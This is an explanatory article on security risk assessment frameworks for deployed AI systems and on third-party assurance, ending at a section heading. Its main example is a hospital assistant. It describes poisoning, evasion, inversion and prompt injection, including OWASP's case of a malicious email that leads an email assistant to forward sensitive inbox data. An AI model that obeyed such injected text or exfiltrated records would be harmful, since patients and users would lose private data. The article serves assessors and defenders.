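# Security risk assessment frameworks for deployed AI systems and their use in third-party assurance

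## What an AI security risk assessment contains

An AI security risk assessment systematically examines how someone could attack a working AI system, what harm the attack would do, and how far existing safeguards reduce that harm. Most of the method comes from ordinary information security, where organisations have kept lists of threats and safeguards for decades. An AI assessment also covers attacks that exploit how a model learns from data or processes text, and it covers suppliers, because one system often depends on several companies that cannot inspect each other's work.

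Since 2021 Microsoft, Google, Databricks and other firms that build or sell AI or security products have published company frameworks, which are sets of risks and safeguards for judging AI systems. Each entry in a framework, called an item, may be a risk, a question or a safeguard, which security specialists call a control. Certification bodies have used some of these frameworks to write requirements, which are statements that an assessed organisation must meet and an outsider can test against evidence such as documents, settings, logs and samples.

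### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system consists of its models and the application, data and infrastructure through which people use them. For example, a hospital might use AI to help answer patients' messages. A patient writes through the hospital's web portal, and a small model, which the hospital trained on its own past messages, sorts the message by urgency. A large language model, which another company trained and runs on its own servers, then reads the message together with the patient's record and drafts an answer. A nurse edits the draft and sends it. The system here includes both models, the portal, the patient records and the other company's servers.

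The hospital controls the portal, the sorting model and its training data, the link to the patient records, and the standing instructions its software adds before every message. It also decides what the assistant may do without a nurse. The model company controls the language model, its training data, the servers, and any filters it applies to the model's output. Some duties fall on both. HITRUST, a certification body that sorts these parts into usage, application and platform layers, expects each company to log inputs and outputs for its own part, but makes the application provider alone responsible for designing the system so that a human can step in.

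The system's boundary also affects what can be certified. If the nurses pasted messages into a public chatbot by hand, the hospital would have an AI-assisted process but, on HITRUST's reading, no AI system of its own to certify.

### Six ways it can go wrong

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks on predictive models, which classify or score things, from attacks on generative models, which produce text or images. The hospital has one predictive model and one generative model.

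The hospital's sorting model is open to evasion, in which an attacker shapes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed-limit signs. A patient who learned which phrases the sorter treats as urgent could push a routine request to the top of the queue. In poisoning, the attacker interferes earlier, during training, by planting bad examples in the data or tampering with the model itself, which is often a file on a server. If the hospital retrains its sorter on incoming messages, anyone with a portal account can write some of its training data.

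Model extraction recovers a model's design or parameters, or produces a working copy of the model. Model inversion targets the training data, in this case other patients' messages. The attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses the confidence scores it returns to infer that data. HITRUST's entry for inversion quotes one definition in which the attacker obtains only data that resembles the training set, and another in which the attacker reconstructs part of the set itself. The difference matters a great deal to the patients concerned, and two frameworks can use the same term for either.

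Prompt injection is the characteristic attack on language models. The model receives the hospital's instructions and the patient's text as one combined input, so an attacker can write text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call the injection direct when the system's user types it, and indirect when it is in other material the model consults, such as a referral letter that a patient attaches in good faith.

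Excessive agency is a design weakness that determines how much damage a successful injection can do. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), defines it as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the output. OWASP traces it to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Its example is an assistant that summarises a person's email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the developer has picked a plugin that can also send them. A malicious incoming email then tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. A read-only plugin, a login with read-only rights or a rule that the owner presses "send" on every message would have prevented this. The hospital's assistant has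 much the same structure, with medical records in place of the inbox.

### One line of a risk register

An assessor turns such a story into an entry that managers can compare with others. The asset is whatever deserves protection. The threat is an event that could harm it. Likelihood is how probable the event is over some period, and impact is how bad the result would be. Controls lower one or the other, and what they leave behind is the remaining risk, which practitioners usually call residual risk. A risk register is a table with one threat to a line:

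| Asset | Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Controls | Remaining risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Instructions hidden in an attached letter make the assistant copy another patient's record into its reply | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | The assistant can open only the sender's record; a nurse approves every reply | Likelihood 2, impact 5 | Head of the portal team |

The figures are invented, but the format is common. Many organisations multiply the two scores and use the product to decide which risks to address first, although it doesn't measure anything. For this line, the product falls from 20 to 10. The two controls limit what a manipulated language model can access and what information can leave the organisation, but they don't make the model harder to manipulate.

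Whether a score of 10 is tolerable is a separate decision. Vassilev and colleagues describe risk as a combination of how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They decline to recommend a tolerable level because it depends so heavily on how the system is used. HITRUST says it aims to reduce risks to an acceptable level and let insurance cover the rest.

Likelihood is usually the least certain number in a risk register entry. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' ranking of the ten main risks to language-model applications against thousands of recorded incidents. Prompt injection came first again, but a ranking by incident counts alone would have left it out of the ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to teams' strong defenses against injection, which mean that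 few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attack seldom did damage in practice, and a hospital filling in its register cannot tell from the count which explanation applies. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and the experts' ranking of that risk matches the incident record much better, according to Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the list.

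### Who asks, who checks and who may rely on the answer

Suppose a neighbouring clinic wants to use the hospital's assistant for its own patients. It can learn about the system's security in several ways.

| Form | Who asks | Who checks | Who may rely on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The hospital | The hospital's own staff | The hospital; others only as far as they trust it |
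| Customer questionnaire | The clinic | The hospital answers, and the clinic reviews the answers | The clinic |
| Auditor's attestation | The hospital, usually because customers want it | An independent auditor | The customers and other readers for whom the auditor wrote the report |
| Certification | The hospital, for the same reason | An independent certification body | Anyone who sees the certificate, within its scope and dates |

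A formal self-assessment is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. The NIST primer *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) says that these declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties or recalls can deal with it. They are therefore poorly suited to systems that could leak medical records. Questionnaires give the clinic exactly the information it wants, but the clinic rarely has the means to check the answers, and the hospital must fill in a new form for every customer.

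An independent examination spares both sides that work. The auditor's report that software buyers see most often is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls. The fuller version also lists the firm's tests and the failures it found. The supplier shares the report with customers in confidence, while a certificate contains far less detail and is shared more widely. The terms "attestation" and "certification" overlap, which causes some confusion. Carnahan and Phelps explain that, in international standards, an attestation is any statement that requirements have been shown to be met, including a supplier's own declaration, and certification is an attestation issued by an independent body.

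The clinic "may rely" on the assurance, but under the definition in the ISO/IEC 17000 standard, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, the assurance does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. The clinic gets an informed opinion, and any guarantee has to come from its contract with the hospital.

Certifiers are usually checked through accreditation, in which another body (UKAS in Britain) confirms that they are competent and impartial. Accreditation does not solve the problem of access to information. Assurance firms say that missing information about the systems they examine is a barrier to their work, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists commercial confidentiality among the reasons companies withhold it. An auditor hired by the hospital can read its standing instructions and logs, but sees only as much of the language model's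 training data as the model company chooses to share.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assurance from audit, a distinction it borrows from business accounting. In the paper's usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find failures to comply. Assurance also examines the process that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement. The paper acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. Standards bodies use the word in roughly the same broad way. ISO/IEC 17000 defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering records and other information and judging them against requirements. This definition does not limit audits to outcomes or make them punitive. Certification schemes generally follow the ISO usage, in which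 the audit supplies the evidence and the certificate states the conclusion.

The meaning of "third party" also varies between sources. Kim and colleagues use it for assessors outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include the hospital's own internal audit office. Carnahan and Phelps require independence from both the supplier and the user, and a customer deciding whether to trust a certificate needs this stricter definition.

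### Certifying a management system and assessing a system

Two of the best-known certificates in this field cover an organisation and its procedures. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets them for an AI management system. Carnahan and Phelps describe a management system as the way an organisation runs the interrelated parts of its business to reach its objectives. Within a stated scope, the certifier checks the organisation's documented policies and procedures against the standard and continues to audit whether the organisation follows them.

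An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covering the hospital's portal would show the clinic that the hospital has a working routine for finding security risks, assigning them to someone and following them up, but not whether a letter with hidden instructions can make the assistant disclose a record. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the same gap, since it "does not certify products or services", according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute. Accreditation also separates management systems from products. UKAS has placed its project for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rules for bodies that certify management systems, whereas product certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065.

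HITRUST argues that ISO/IEC 42001 intentionally avoids going deep into security because it has so much else to cover, including whether climate change is relevant to the organisation. HITRUST has an interest in saying this because it sells its own security certificate. However, its published comparison supports the point, listing counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001 for only 12 of HITRUST's 44 AI security requirements.

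An assessment of the particular system would examine which records the assistant can open, whether the nurse's approval can be skipped, and what happened when testers attached hostile letters. This is closer to what the clinic wants to know, but it goes out of date faster. The model company may replace the language model next month, and the test results would then describe a system that no longer exists, whereas a sound management routine ought to trigger a new test. The two kinds of assessment cover different things, so a buyer with only one of them has a gap. An assessment's scope can also leave a gap. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, which is not shown to be safe by a standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but leaves out the heating element. Similarly, a certificate for the hospital's portal that excludes the language model does not show that the portal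 is secure.

### From advice to a requirement

An item can be sound advice and still give an assessor nothing to check. In 2021 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to integrate machine-learning applications into their overall cyber-resilience strategy, and almost any hospital could say that it had done so. Carnahan and Phelps hold that a standard for this kind of work should contain "requirements for objective verification". For a recurring safeguard, this means the item must state who acts, what they do, how often they do it and what record they keep. If it doesn't name an actor, the hospital and the model company can each assume that the other is responsible. If it doesn't name an action, they will argue over what counts. Without a frequency, one backup from two years ago would satisfy the item, and without a record, the assessor has only somebody's word.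 A testable version for the hospital might read: every night the portal team copies the assistant's standing instructions and settings to separate storage, and it keeps the log of each copy for a year.

HITRUST cites the ENISA advice as a source for its backup requirement, but rewrites it into eight elements that an assessor scores separately. Seven cover what to back up, including training data, models, plugins and configurations, and the eighth requires the organisation to manage those backups under its own backup policy. The assessor looks for a policy and a procedure, tests a sample where possible to see whether the backups exist, and checks whether the organisation measures the control's performance and deals with the problems it finds.

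HITRUST's backup requirement leaves the frequency to the organisation's own policy, so a hospital that backs up nightly and one that backs up twice a year could both pass. None of the requirement's eight elements covers a trial restore, so unless the hospital's policy calls for one, it could meet all eight without ever having restored the assistant from a backup. Carnahan and Phelps prefer standards that specify performance where possible. Such a standard might state the pressure a water pipe must withstand and let the maker choose the material, whereas a design standard might require copper of a certain gauge. HITRUST's requirement is closer to a design standard, because it establishes that the copies exist but not that the assistant can be restored from them.

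## 2021: Microsoft's assessment and Germany's audit criteria

On 9 December 2021 Microsoft released an AI security risk assessment, a set of sixteen entries written for an organisation's own engineers and security staff to judge how well their AI systems were protected. Germany's federal security office had published a catalogue on much the same subject that February, but wrote it for outside auditors who have to reach a verdict.

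### Why Microsoft adapted an existing standard

Microsoft based the case for its assessment on a survey of 28 organisations, which ranged from Fortune 500 companies to governments and non-profits. It reports that 25 of them lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and were looking for guidance. Only three had taken steps to protect such systems, according to Dark Reading's *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022*. Most worried about poisoning, and one financial technology firm feared that an attacker could skew its model's recommendations. This is a small sample for a claim about "most industry practitioners", which is how Microsoft presents the result, but the count leaves little doubt that unprepared organisations were easy to find.

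Microsoft decided against inventing a new process, arguing in its launch post that security professionals were already overwhelmed and could adapt existing software security practice to the new attacks. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who worked on the assessment, told Dark Reading that nobody could expect these people to get a doctorate in machine learning before securing it. Academic work on adversarial machine learning mostly studies the model itself, and Microsoft also argued in the post that relying too heavily on this work oversimplified the problem. This seems right for a system like the hospital's, because someone who can overwrite the sorting model's file on a server doesn't need a cleverly worded message.

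Microsoft took controls from the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001:2013 and applied them to the stages of building and running an AI system, from collecting data to responding to an attack. Anyone who has been through an ISO audit will recognise most of the result. For instance, a company that already keeps an inventory of servers and laptops adds its datasets and gives each dataset an access policy. Microsoft expected many readers to have some or all of the original controls in place, whether for ISO or for another catalogue such as PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard. It told organisations without a working security programme to build one before using the assessment.

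### Eight areas and sixteen entries

Microsoft divides the subject into one administrative area and seven technical ones.

| Area | Entries | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Security policies | 0 | Written policies on machine learning and information security |
| Data collection | 5 | Trusted sources, labels for sensitive data, storage, checks before use, a record of changes |
| Data processing | 2 | Secure pipelines, and care with subsets of a dataset |
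| Model training | 4 | Code review, validation under realistic conditions, overfitting, version numbers |
| Model deployment | 2 | Security testing before release, and management of the network |
| System monitoring | 1 | Logs and their review |
| Incident management | 1 | Reporting, escalation and rehearsal |
| Business continuity | 1 | Recovery plans for critical AI systems, and tests of those plans |

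The overview includes an area for security policies, but the assessment has no entries for it. Eleven of the sixteen entries concern data and training, so the assessment covers the sorting model the hospital built itself much more fully than the language model it rents. Microsoft promises in its introduction to address the AI supply chain, but no entry deals specifically with a model bought from another company.

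An entry has up to four parts: an objective, a control, a threat statement and guidance. In the entry on data sources, the objective is to protect the integrity of the data that goes into AI systems. The control is to collect data from trusted sources, keep a list of those sources, and have managers approve and document any exception. The threat statement is that, without the control, untrusted data could contain sensitive personal information, harm the model's performance or put the organisation in breach of its obligations. The guidance suggests vendor-neutral ways to meet the control, such as recording the source with the data itself and giving every dataset an owner.

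Under that guidance, organisations should treat data from a running system's users as new data when they use it for retraining, rather than trusting it automatically. If the hospital followed this advice, it would review patients' messages before retraining its sorter on them, which would block the easiest way to poison it.

Microsoft also recommends that organisations check a dataset's cryptographic hash before anyone uses it. The hash is a short string computed from the data, and it changes if anyone alters a single record. If an organisation finds that a model in production was trained on untracked data, it should withdraw the model until it can match the model to a known dataset. For models that detect malicious software, Microsoft recommends validating on programs newer than any in the training set. A random split would let the model learn from attacks later than those it is tested on,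 which would inflate its score because it can't do this in use.

### Five severity levels and five attacks

Microsoft suggests five severity levels. Critical covers models that learn from legally regulated data, such as health records, and models whose compromise could injure people, halt critical infrastructure or badly damage the business. High covers models with confidential data or a large but contained effect on the business. Medium includes business-facing but noncritical applications and experimental models that hold information about production models. Low covers models outside production that hold no such information. Informational covers unclassified data from a vetted source and, like low, models outside production.

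These descriptions overlap. "Sensitive personal data" appears under both critical and high, so a retailer whose model was trained on customers' home addresses could defend either rating. An experimental model can be rated low or informational. Microsoft also rates different things in different passages. It first asks the organisation to rate each control by how much omitting it would harm the business. It then uses the five levels to rate a model by its data and use, and a separate table to rate types of attack. The text contains no method for combining the three ratings.

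The table of attacks covers extraction, evasion, inversion and poisoning, as well as inference, in which an attacker learns facts about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record. Each attack gets a low, medium or high rating for likelihood, impact and exploitability. The last two columns below are an illustration, not part of Microsoft's method, and multiply the ratings, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

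| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability | Illustration: all three multiplied | Illustration: likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | High | Medium | High | 18 | 6 |
| Inversion | Medium | High | Medium | 12 | 6 |
| Extraction | High | Low | High | 9 | 3 |
| Inference | Medium | Medium | Medium | 8 | 4 |
| Poisoning | Low | High | Low | 3 | 3 |

Multiplying all three ratings puts evasion first by a wide margin and poisoning last. Ranking by impact alone puts inversion and poisoning joint first and extraction last. Multiplying suits a team with many moderate problems and a limited budget, while ranking by impact suits one that could not survive a single bad event. Microsoft gives no rule for choosing between the two methods, though the choice determines whether the team spends its money on defending against hostile inputs or on securing its training data.

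The likelihood and exploitability ratings are identical in every row, so multiplying all three ratings counts the same judgement twice. Without the duplicate, evasion and inversion tie, and inference moves ahead of extraction. Microsoft says that likelihood depends on how available the model and the attack techniques are to attackers, which already sounds like exploitability, and it never defines exploitability separately.

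This would matter little if readers used the table as Microsoft intended. Microsoft calls the matrix "basic" and suggests that security architects, machine-learning engineers and members of an AI red team, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, meet to fill in their own version. If the hospital retrains its sorter on patients' messages, its staff could reasonably rate poisoning high in all three columns. That would raise poisoning's score from 3, which puts it at the bottom of the list under Microsoft's ratings, to 27, the maximum.

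### The controls as an auditor would read them

The entry on data sources is almost testable when judged by actor, action, frequency and record. It requires managers to approve exceptions and the organisation to document them, but it sets no frequency for updating the list of trusted sources. The hash check is easier to test, because an auditor can pick a dataset, recompute its hash and compare the result with the recorded one.

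Other entries have more basic flaws. Under model versioning, Microsoft lists this control: "Models are continuously retrained as new training data flows into training pipelines." That is a description of how some organisations work, not a safeguard. The threat is that nobody can find the model involved after an incident, and the guidance sensibly addresses it by giving every newly trained model its own version number. But an auditor who tested the control as written would pass a company that retrained every night without numbering its models, and fail one that had trained a single model, labelled it carefully and never retrained it.

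The entry on incident roles has a similar fault. The threat is that analysts have no formal playbook during an investigation, but the control is to collect security logs in a central location, which doesn't give them one. That control would fit the previous entry, on monitoring, where the threat is missing logs. The monitoring entry's own control is only a statement that logging is "vital", which isn't a requirement an organisation can meet or fail. The control for network security likewise states that good network management is important.

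The drafting is also uneven in smaller ways. Only two of the seven areas with entries have an objective. One item of guidance on security testing is a statement that an organisation hasn't defined its acceptance criteria, which reads like a leftover audit finding rather than a recommendation. Another item reads, in full, "Ensure that processes exist." Microsoft recommends repeating the assessment regularly to track progress, but provides no scale for how fully an organisation has implemented a control, so two assessors could record different progress from the same facts.

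Much of this criticism holds Microsoft to a standard it did not set itself. Microsoft wanted its ratings to guide risk decisions, not to prescribe activities. It explained that prescriptive guidance would need more context, such as the platform, data type and choice of algorithm. An organisation may accept a critical risk and use a compensating safeguard, and it should document any guidance it cannot follow. An engineer who reads the versioning entry charitably will simply number the models.

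That defence applies to the missing frequencies and thresholds, but not to a control that addresses the wrong threat, which can mislead a company's own staff as easily as an auditor. Microsoft also claimed more at the launch, when it offered the framework to organisations that wanted to "reliably audit, track, and improve" the security of their AI systems. The text supports tracking and improvement reasonably well, but somebody would have to rewrite a good part of it before using it for an audit.

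The assessment's age is also a problem. None of the sixteen entries mentions prompt injection, a language model's standing instructions, or what a model may do with the tools it can reach. The entry closest to prompt injection is evasion, in which the attacker also shapes an input. But one of Microsoft's remedies for hostile inputs is adversarial retraining, which means training the model on attacks until it resists them, and the hospital cannot retrain a language model it does not own. The hospital has to limit what the model can read and send, which the 2021 text barely covers.

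### Germany's catalogue for auditors

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) set a security baseline that independent auditors can assess in AI cloud services in its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, dated 2 February 2021. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, a page of questions and answers about AIC4, explains why the criteria apply to cloud services. A cloud provider and its customer must each analyse their own risks, but the customer usually can't see how the provider has protected the service. An audit report is meant to give the customer that information.

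AIC4 has criteria in seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. BSI has no mandate on ethical questions, so the criteria cover bias only where it affects information security. An AIC4 audit examines who can access training data but does not assess whether a provider handles personal data lawfully. BSI wrote the criteria with familiar techniques in mind, such as random forests and deep neural networks that classify images or process text and speech.

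AIC4 extends C5, BSI's older criteria for general cloud security, and covers only what AI adds. For example, C5 requires a provider to manage risk systematically, and AIC4's criterion SR-02 adds that this process must include AI-specific attacks. Microsoft, by contrast, had reworded its ISO base for AI and combined it with the new material in one document. BSI's method avoids that duplication, but the customer has to obtain and read two reports. BSI says that AIC4 could in principle build on a comparable catalogue instead of C5, but the audit firm KPMG, which sells AIC4 assessments, says that the provider must hold a valid C5 attestation before an assessment can go ahead.

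AIC4 sets no pass mark for robustness, meaning how well a model holds up against unusual or hostile inputs, because BSI acknowledges that how far anyone can audit it is an open question. Instead, the provider must analyse the consequences of weak robustness, put safeguards in place and disclose the limits of those safeguards in the report. AIC4 treats explainability similarly. The provider decides whether its service needs it, and the report documents that decision and what followed from it.

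AIC4 gives an auditor something definite to check. Microsoft's entry on security testing says that production models should be "adequately secured", which leaves the auditor to decide what is adequate. Under AIC4, the auditor can ask for the provider's analysis, look for the safeguards it describes and compare the stated limits with the test records. However, a provider could do all of this properly and still run a model that the first determined attacker could compromise. BSI acknowledges that an audit report by itself does not imply that a service is robust or reliable enough for a particular use, and that the customer bears any remaining risk. It recommends that customers request new reports regularly, perhaps once a year, and analyse them in depth.

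BSI contrasts AIC4 with ALTAI, a European Union expert group's self-assessment questionnaire that, according to BSI, no auditor could formally check. Microsoft's assessment is closer to ALTAI in this respect, although it covers only security. Customers of a cloud service may find such a questionnaire difficult to answer on their own, because the provider has many of the answers.

Nobody has an official count of how many providers use AIC4. The catalogue is voluntary, auditors don't report their audits to BSI, and BSI doesn't review the results. Cognigy, which sells software for automating customer service, has gone through an audit. Its *Explainable AI* advertises the benefits of "AIC4-audited" AI. KPMG offers to help companies obtain "AIC4 certification", but BSI says that no certification procedure exists. The most official document a provider can currently get is an auditor's attestation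 report, so buyers should ask to see it when a supplier claims to be certified.

BSI has decided not to update the current version of AIC4, which is now ageing, because international work on criteria and test methods is still moving quickly. It has, however, replaced the 2020 edition of C5, as heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reported. The new edition, C5:2026, has 168 criteria and applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. AIC4 relies on C5 for everything that isn't specific to AI, so auditors will have to check whether it still works with the new edition. AIC4 remains useful as a point of comparison, and the Cloud Security Alliance has matched its own AI controls against it.

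BSI has put its newer AI work into other documents. One is a catalogue for the financial sector. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, from the German security consultancy usd, describes it as translating the EU AI Act's abstract requirements into a practical testing framework. In July 2026, BSI published a draft of the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5, and invited comments until 31 August. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that the first criteria form a baseline for any AI technology or application. The draft addresses operators as well as providers. Its audit method follows C5 and builds on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts. usd does not present A5 as a replacement for AIC4, though a general baseline from BSI would reduce the need for the older catalogue.

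### What Microsoft wrote next

Microsoft still lists the 2021 assessment among its resources for AI red teams. Its newer criteria are in separate documents, and they correct several of the faults described above.

Microsoft's security response centre uses a severity classification to sort reports of vulnerabilities in the company's own AI products. The 2021 table gave each attack one rating, but the rating now depends on the facts of the case. Prompt injection is rated critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. It is rated important, one level lower, if the user has to click something first. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats the report as a content issue and assesses it separately. Poisoning is rated critical when the model's decisions or output reach other people,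 and low when they reach only the attacker.

On this scale, a letter that made the hospital's assistant put another patient's record into a reply would probably rate as "important", because a nurse must approve the reply before it is sent. Without this approval, the same flaw would be "critical". A team can debate a rule like this in specific terms, which was hardly possible when the ratings were only "high" or "medium".

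The order of some attacks has also changed. In 2021 extraction had the lowest impact of the five and inversion one of the highest. The current classification rates copying a confidential model as critical and reconstructing confidential training records as only important. This reversal may be because the two documents serve different readers. The 2021 table was a starting point for any organisation, and many organisations had more to lose from leaked personal data than from a copied model. In the current classification, Microsoft, which owns valuable models, is rating flaws in its own products, so a hospital that adopted the scale unchanged would also be adopting a model company's priorities.

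The classification still requires judgement. An attack that infers information from a model counts only if the attacker can reach a "sufficient level" of confidence or accuracy, which Microsoft does not quantify. The company also reserves the right to classify anything not on the list as it sees fit.

Microsoft's cloud security benchmark, a catalogue of recommended controls for Azure customers, now has seven controls for AI. Microsoft asks customers to deploy only approved models, filter content at several stages, give the model standing safety instructions, limit what agents can do, require human approval for critical actions, monitor for attacks, and continuously test their systems with simulated attacks. The controls focus on language models and agents, which the 2021 text left out.

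These controls are much easier to audit than the 2021 entries. For approved models, the benchmark describes an Azure setting that blocks deployment of any model not on a list. The customer then tries to deploy one model from the list and one that isn't on it, and the system logs both attempts. An auditor could inspect the setting, read the log and repeat the test in a few minutes. The benchmark also recommends monthly or quarterly red-team exercises, whereas the 2021 text usually gave no frequency. However, much of the detail names Azure products, so a customer of another cloud would have to find equivalents. The worked examples all end successfully, for instance with a chatbot blocking injection attempts, but they are imagined scenarios, not test results.

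Each control comes with a crosswalk to other standards, including the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, and the matches vary in quality. The crosswalk matches limits on agents to ISO's access controls, which fit well. It matches human approval to A.5.17, which covers passwords and similar credentials, and A.6.8, which covers reporting security events. Neither requires a person to approve what an AI system does, so a company could satisfy both and still let its agent transfer money unsupervised. An auditor who trusted the crosswalk would therefore accept the wrong evidence.

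Microsoft also hired NetSPI, a security testing firm, to test its products. The available account comes from NetSPI, which says it built an AI testing framework with Microsoft because no established standard existed. Microsoft had its classification of vulnerabilities but no agreed way to look for them. Daniel Moore, Microsoft's principal security assurance engineer, says that without structured criteria any testing would have been "completely ad-hoc", with no way to establish scope, severity or coverage. The two companies drafted the framework, had Microsoft's AI experts review it, and adjusted it after trials on real systems.

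NetSPI reports that 28 tests informed more than 70 products and found 126 vulnerabilities. The average of four or five per test suggests that the work found problems ordinary development had missed. But the figures come from a vendor's success story about a client, which gives too little detail to judge the framework. NetSPI does not break the vulnerabilities down by severity, list the test cases or compare the results with those of any other method. The amount of testing is also unclear, because Moore describes about 70 product tests over two years, while NetSPI's figures imply that each test informed two or three products.

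NetSPI is a separate company, but Microsoft paid it to test Microsoft's products, and the two companies wrote the criteria together. NetSPI's results are therefore weaker evidence for a customer than an independent assessment against a published standard would be. According to NetSPI, Microsoft can show customers evidence of completed tests, their outcomes and the fixes. A customer would need to see that evidence for the product it is buying, because the totals cover more than 70 products.

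## 2023 to 2024: Google's and Databricks' frameworks

Microsoft's 2021 assessment suits an organisation that collects data, trains a model and deploys it, but it is less useful to a company that rents a language model and so has no training stage to secure. Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023. Databricks, which sells a platform for storing data and building AI, published the Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF) in 2024. Both companies arrange their lists of risks mainly by the parts of a system, such as its data, models and applications.

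### What language models added

In ordinary software, the code determines what happens to a user's input. A model's behaviour also depends on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Google's *SAIF risk map components* explains that tampering with the weights can therefore do as much damage as rewriting the code. This was already true of the models Microsoft had in mind. Language models also take instructions in ordinary language, and the user's wording directly affects what they do, which made prompt injection possible. Developers also connect these models to other software, and every connection increases the harm a successful attack can do. Frameworks now needed items for the text going into the model, the text coming out and the tools the model can use.

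Components are also easier than stages to divide between companies. The hospital can do little with advice on training a language model that another company has already trained, but it can go through a list of components, mark the ones it owns and ask the model company about the rest. Both frameworks still make some use of stages. Google counts "training, tuning and evaluation" as a component, although it is an activity, and Databricks sorts its components into four stages of work.

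### Google's six core elements

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) began as general advice. Google's *Why SAIF?* describes it as a public version of the framework the company uses internally to secure its AI. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach* explains the six core elements of the 2023 version.

| Core element | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|
| Expand strong security foundations to AI | Find out which existing controls still work, fill the gaps, keep track of code and training data, and retrain the security staff already employed |
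| Extend detection and response | Learn which threats fit the organisation's use of AI, and prepare for harmful output as well as attacks |
| Automate defences | Use AI for slow jobs such as analysing malicious software, and leave important decisions to people |
| Harmonise controls across platforms | Review the use of AI periodically and cut down on overlapping tools and frameworks |
| Adapt controls and speed up feedback | Attack the organisation's own systems and feed the findings back into their defences |
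| Put AI risks in their business context | List every model with its risks, settle who is responsible for what, and protect the most consequential uses most heavily |

Google presents the elements as measures to use together rather than steps to follow in order. Before applying them, it advises organisations to work out what they want AI to do, assemble a team that includes lawyers and data scientists as well as security staff, and teach everyone the basics.

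Most of this is sensible, but almost none of it would help an assessor. The third element is mostly about using AI to defend an organisation, not about whether the hospital's assistant is secure. Under the fourth, Google recommends using as few control frameworks as possible, and applies this advice to new AI frameworks, a category that includes SAIF itself. A well-run hospital could claim to follow all six elements, and an outsider would struggle to disprove it.

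### The risk map

The risk map is the part of SAIF that resembles Microsoft's list. Google's *SAIF Map* divides a system into four areas, which between them have twelve components:

- Data: sources, filtering and processing, and training data.
- Infrastructure: frameworks and code; training, tuning and evaluation; storage; and the servers that run the model.
- Model: the model itself, input handling and output handling.
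- Application: the application and any agents it calls on. An agent here is software that carries out tasks for the user or for another program.

Google places 15 risks on this map. Curry and Beanish gave that number in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, and Google's site lists the same 15. Google's *Risks* assigns each risk to model creators (who train or develop models), model consumers (who build products on them), or both.

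| Who can reduce the risk, according to Google | Risks |
|---|---|
| Creators only | Data poisoning; unauthorised training data; model source tampering; excessive data handling |
| Creators and consumers | Model exfiltration (theft of the model); model deployment tampering; prompt injection; model evasion; sensitive data disclosure; inferred sensitive data |
| Consumers only | Denial of service; model reverse engineering; insecure integrated component; insecure model output; rogue actions |

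The hospital is the creator of its sorting model and a consumer of the language model it rents. It has to consider all 15 risks for the sorting model, but only the 11 in the last two rows for the language model. Microsoft's assessment did not separate creators from consumers, so a small organisation that rents its model would save a good deal of time by using Google's.

The division is not entirely reliable, though. Google assigns only to creators the risk of excessive data handling, which means collecting, keeping or sharing user data beyond what the relevant policies allow. Yet Google's *Controls* matches two specific controls to this risk, and consumers have a part in both. They share the management of user data with creators, and only consumers are listed as able to inform users of AI risks and give them control over their data. Google's real-world example is Samsung, a consumer of another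 company's model, which banned ChatGPT after finding that private code had leaked through prompts. A hospital that stores thousands of patients' messages would be mistaken to leave this risk to its supplier because the table assigns it to creators.

Google lists 24 controls in six groups. Four groups match the areas of the map. The other two, assurance and governance, cover work such as red teaming, incident response and staff policies, which Google recommends for every risk. Most descriptions are a single sentence. For example, the description of threat detection is "detect and alert on internal or external attacks on AI assets, infrastructure, and products".

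### Following prompt injection across the map

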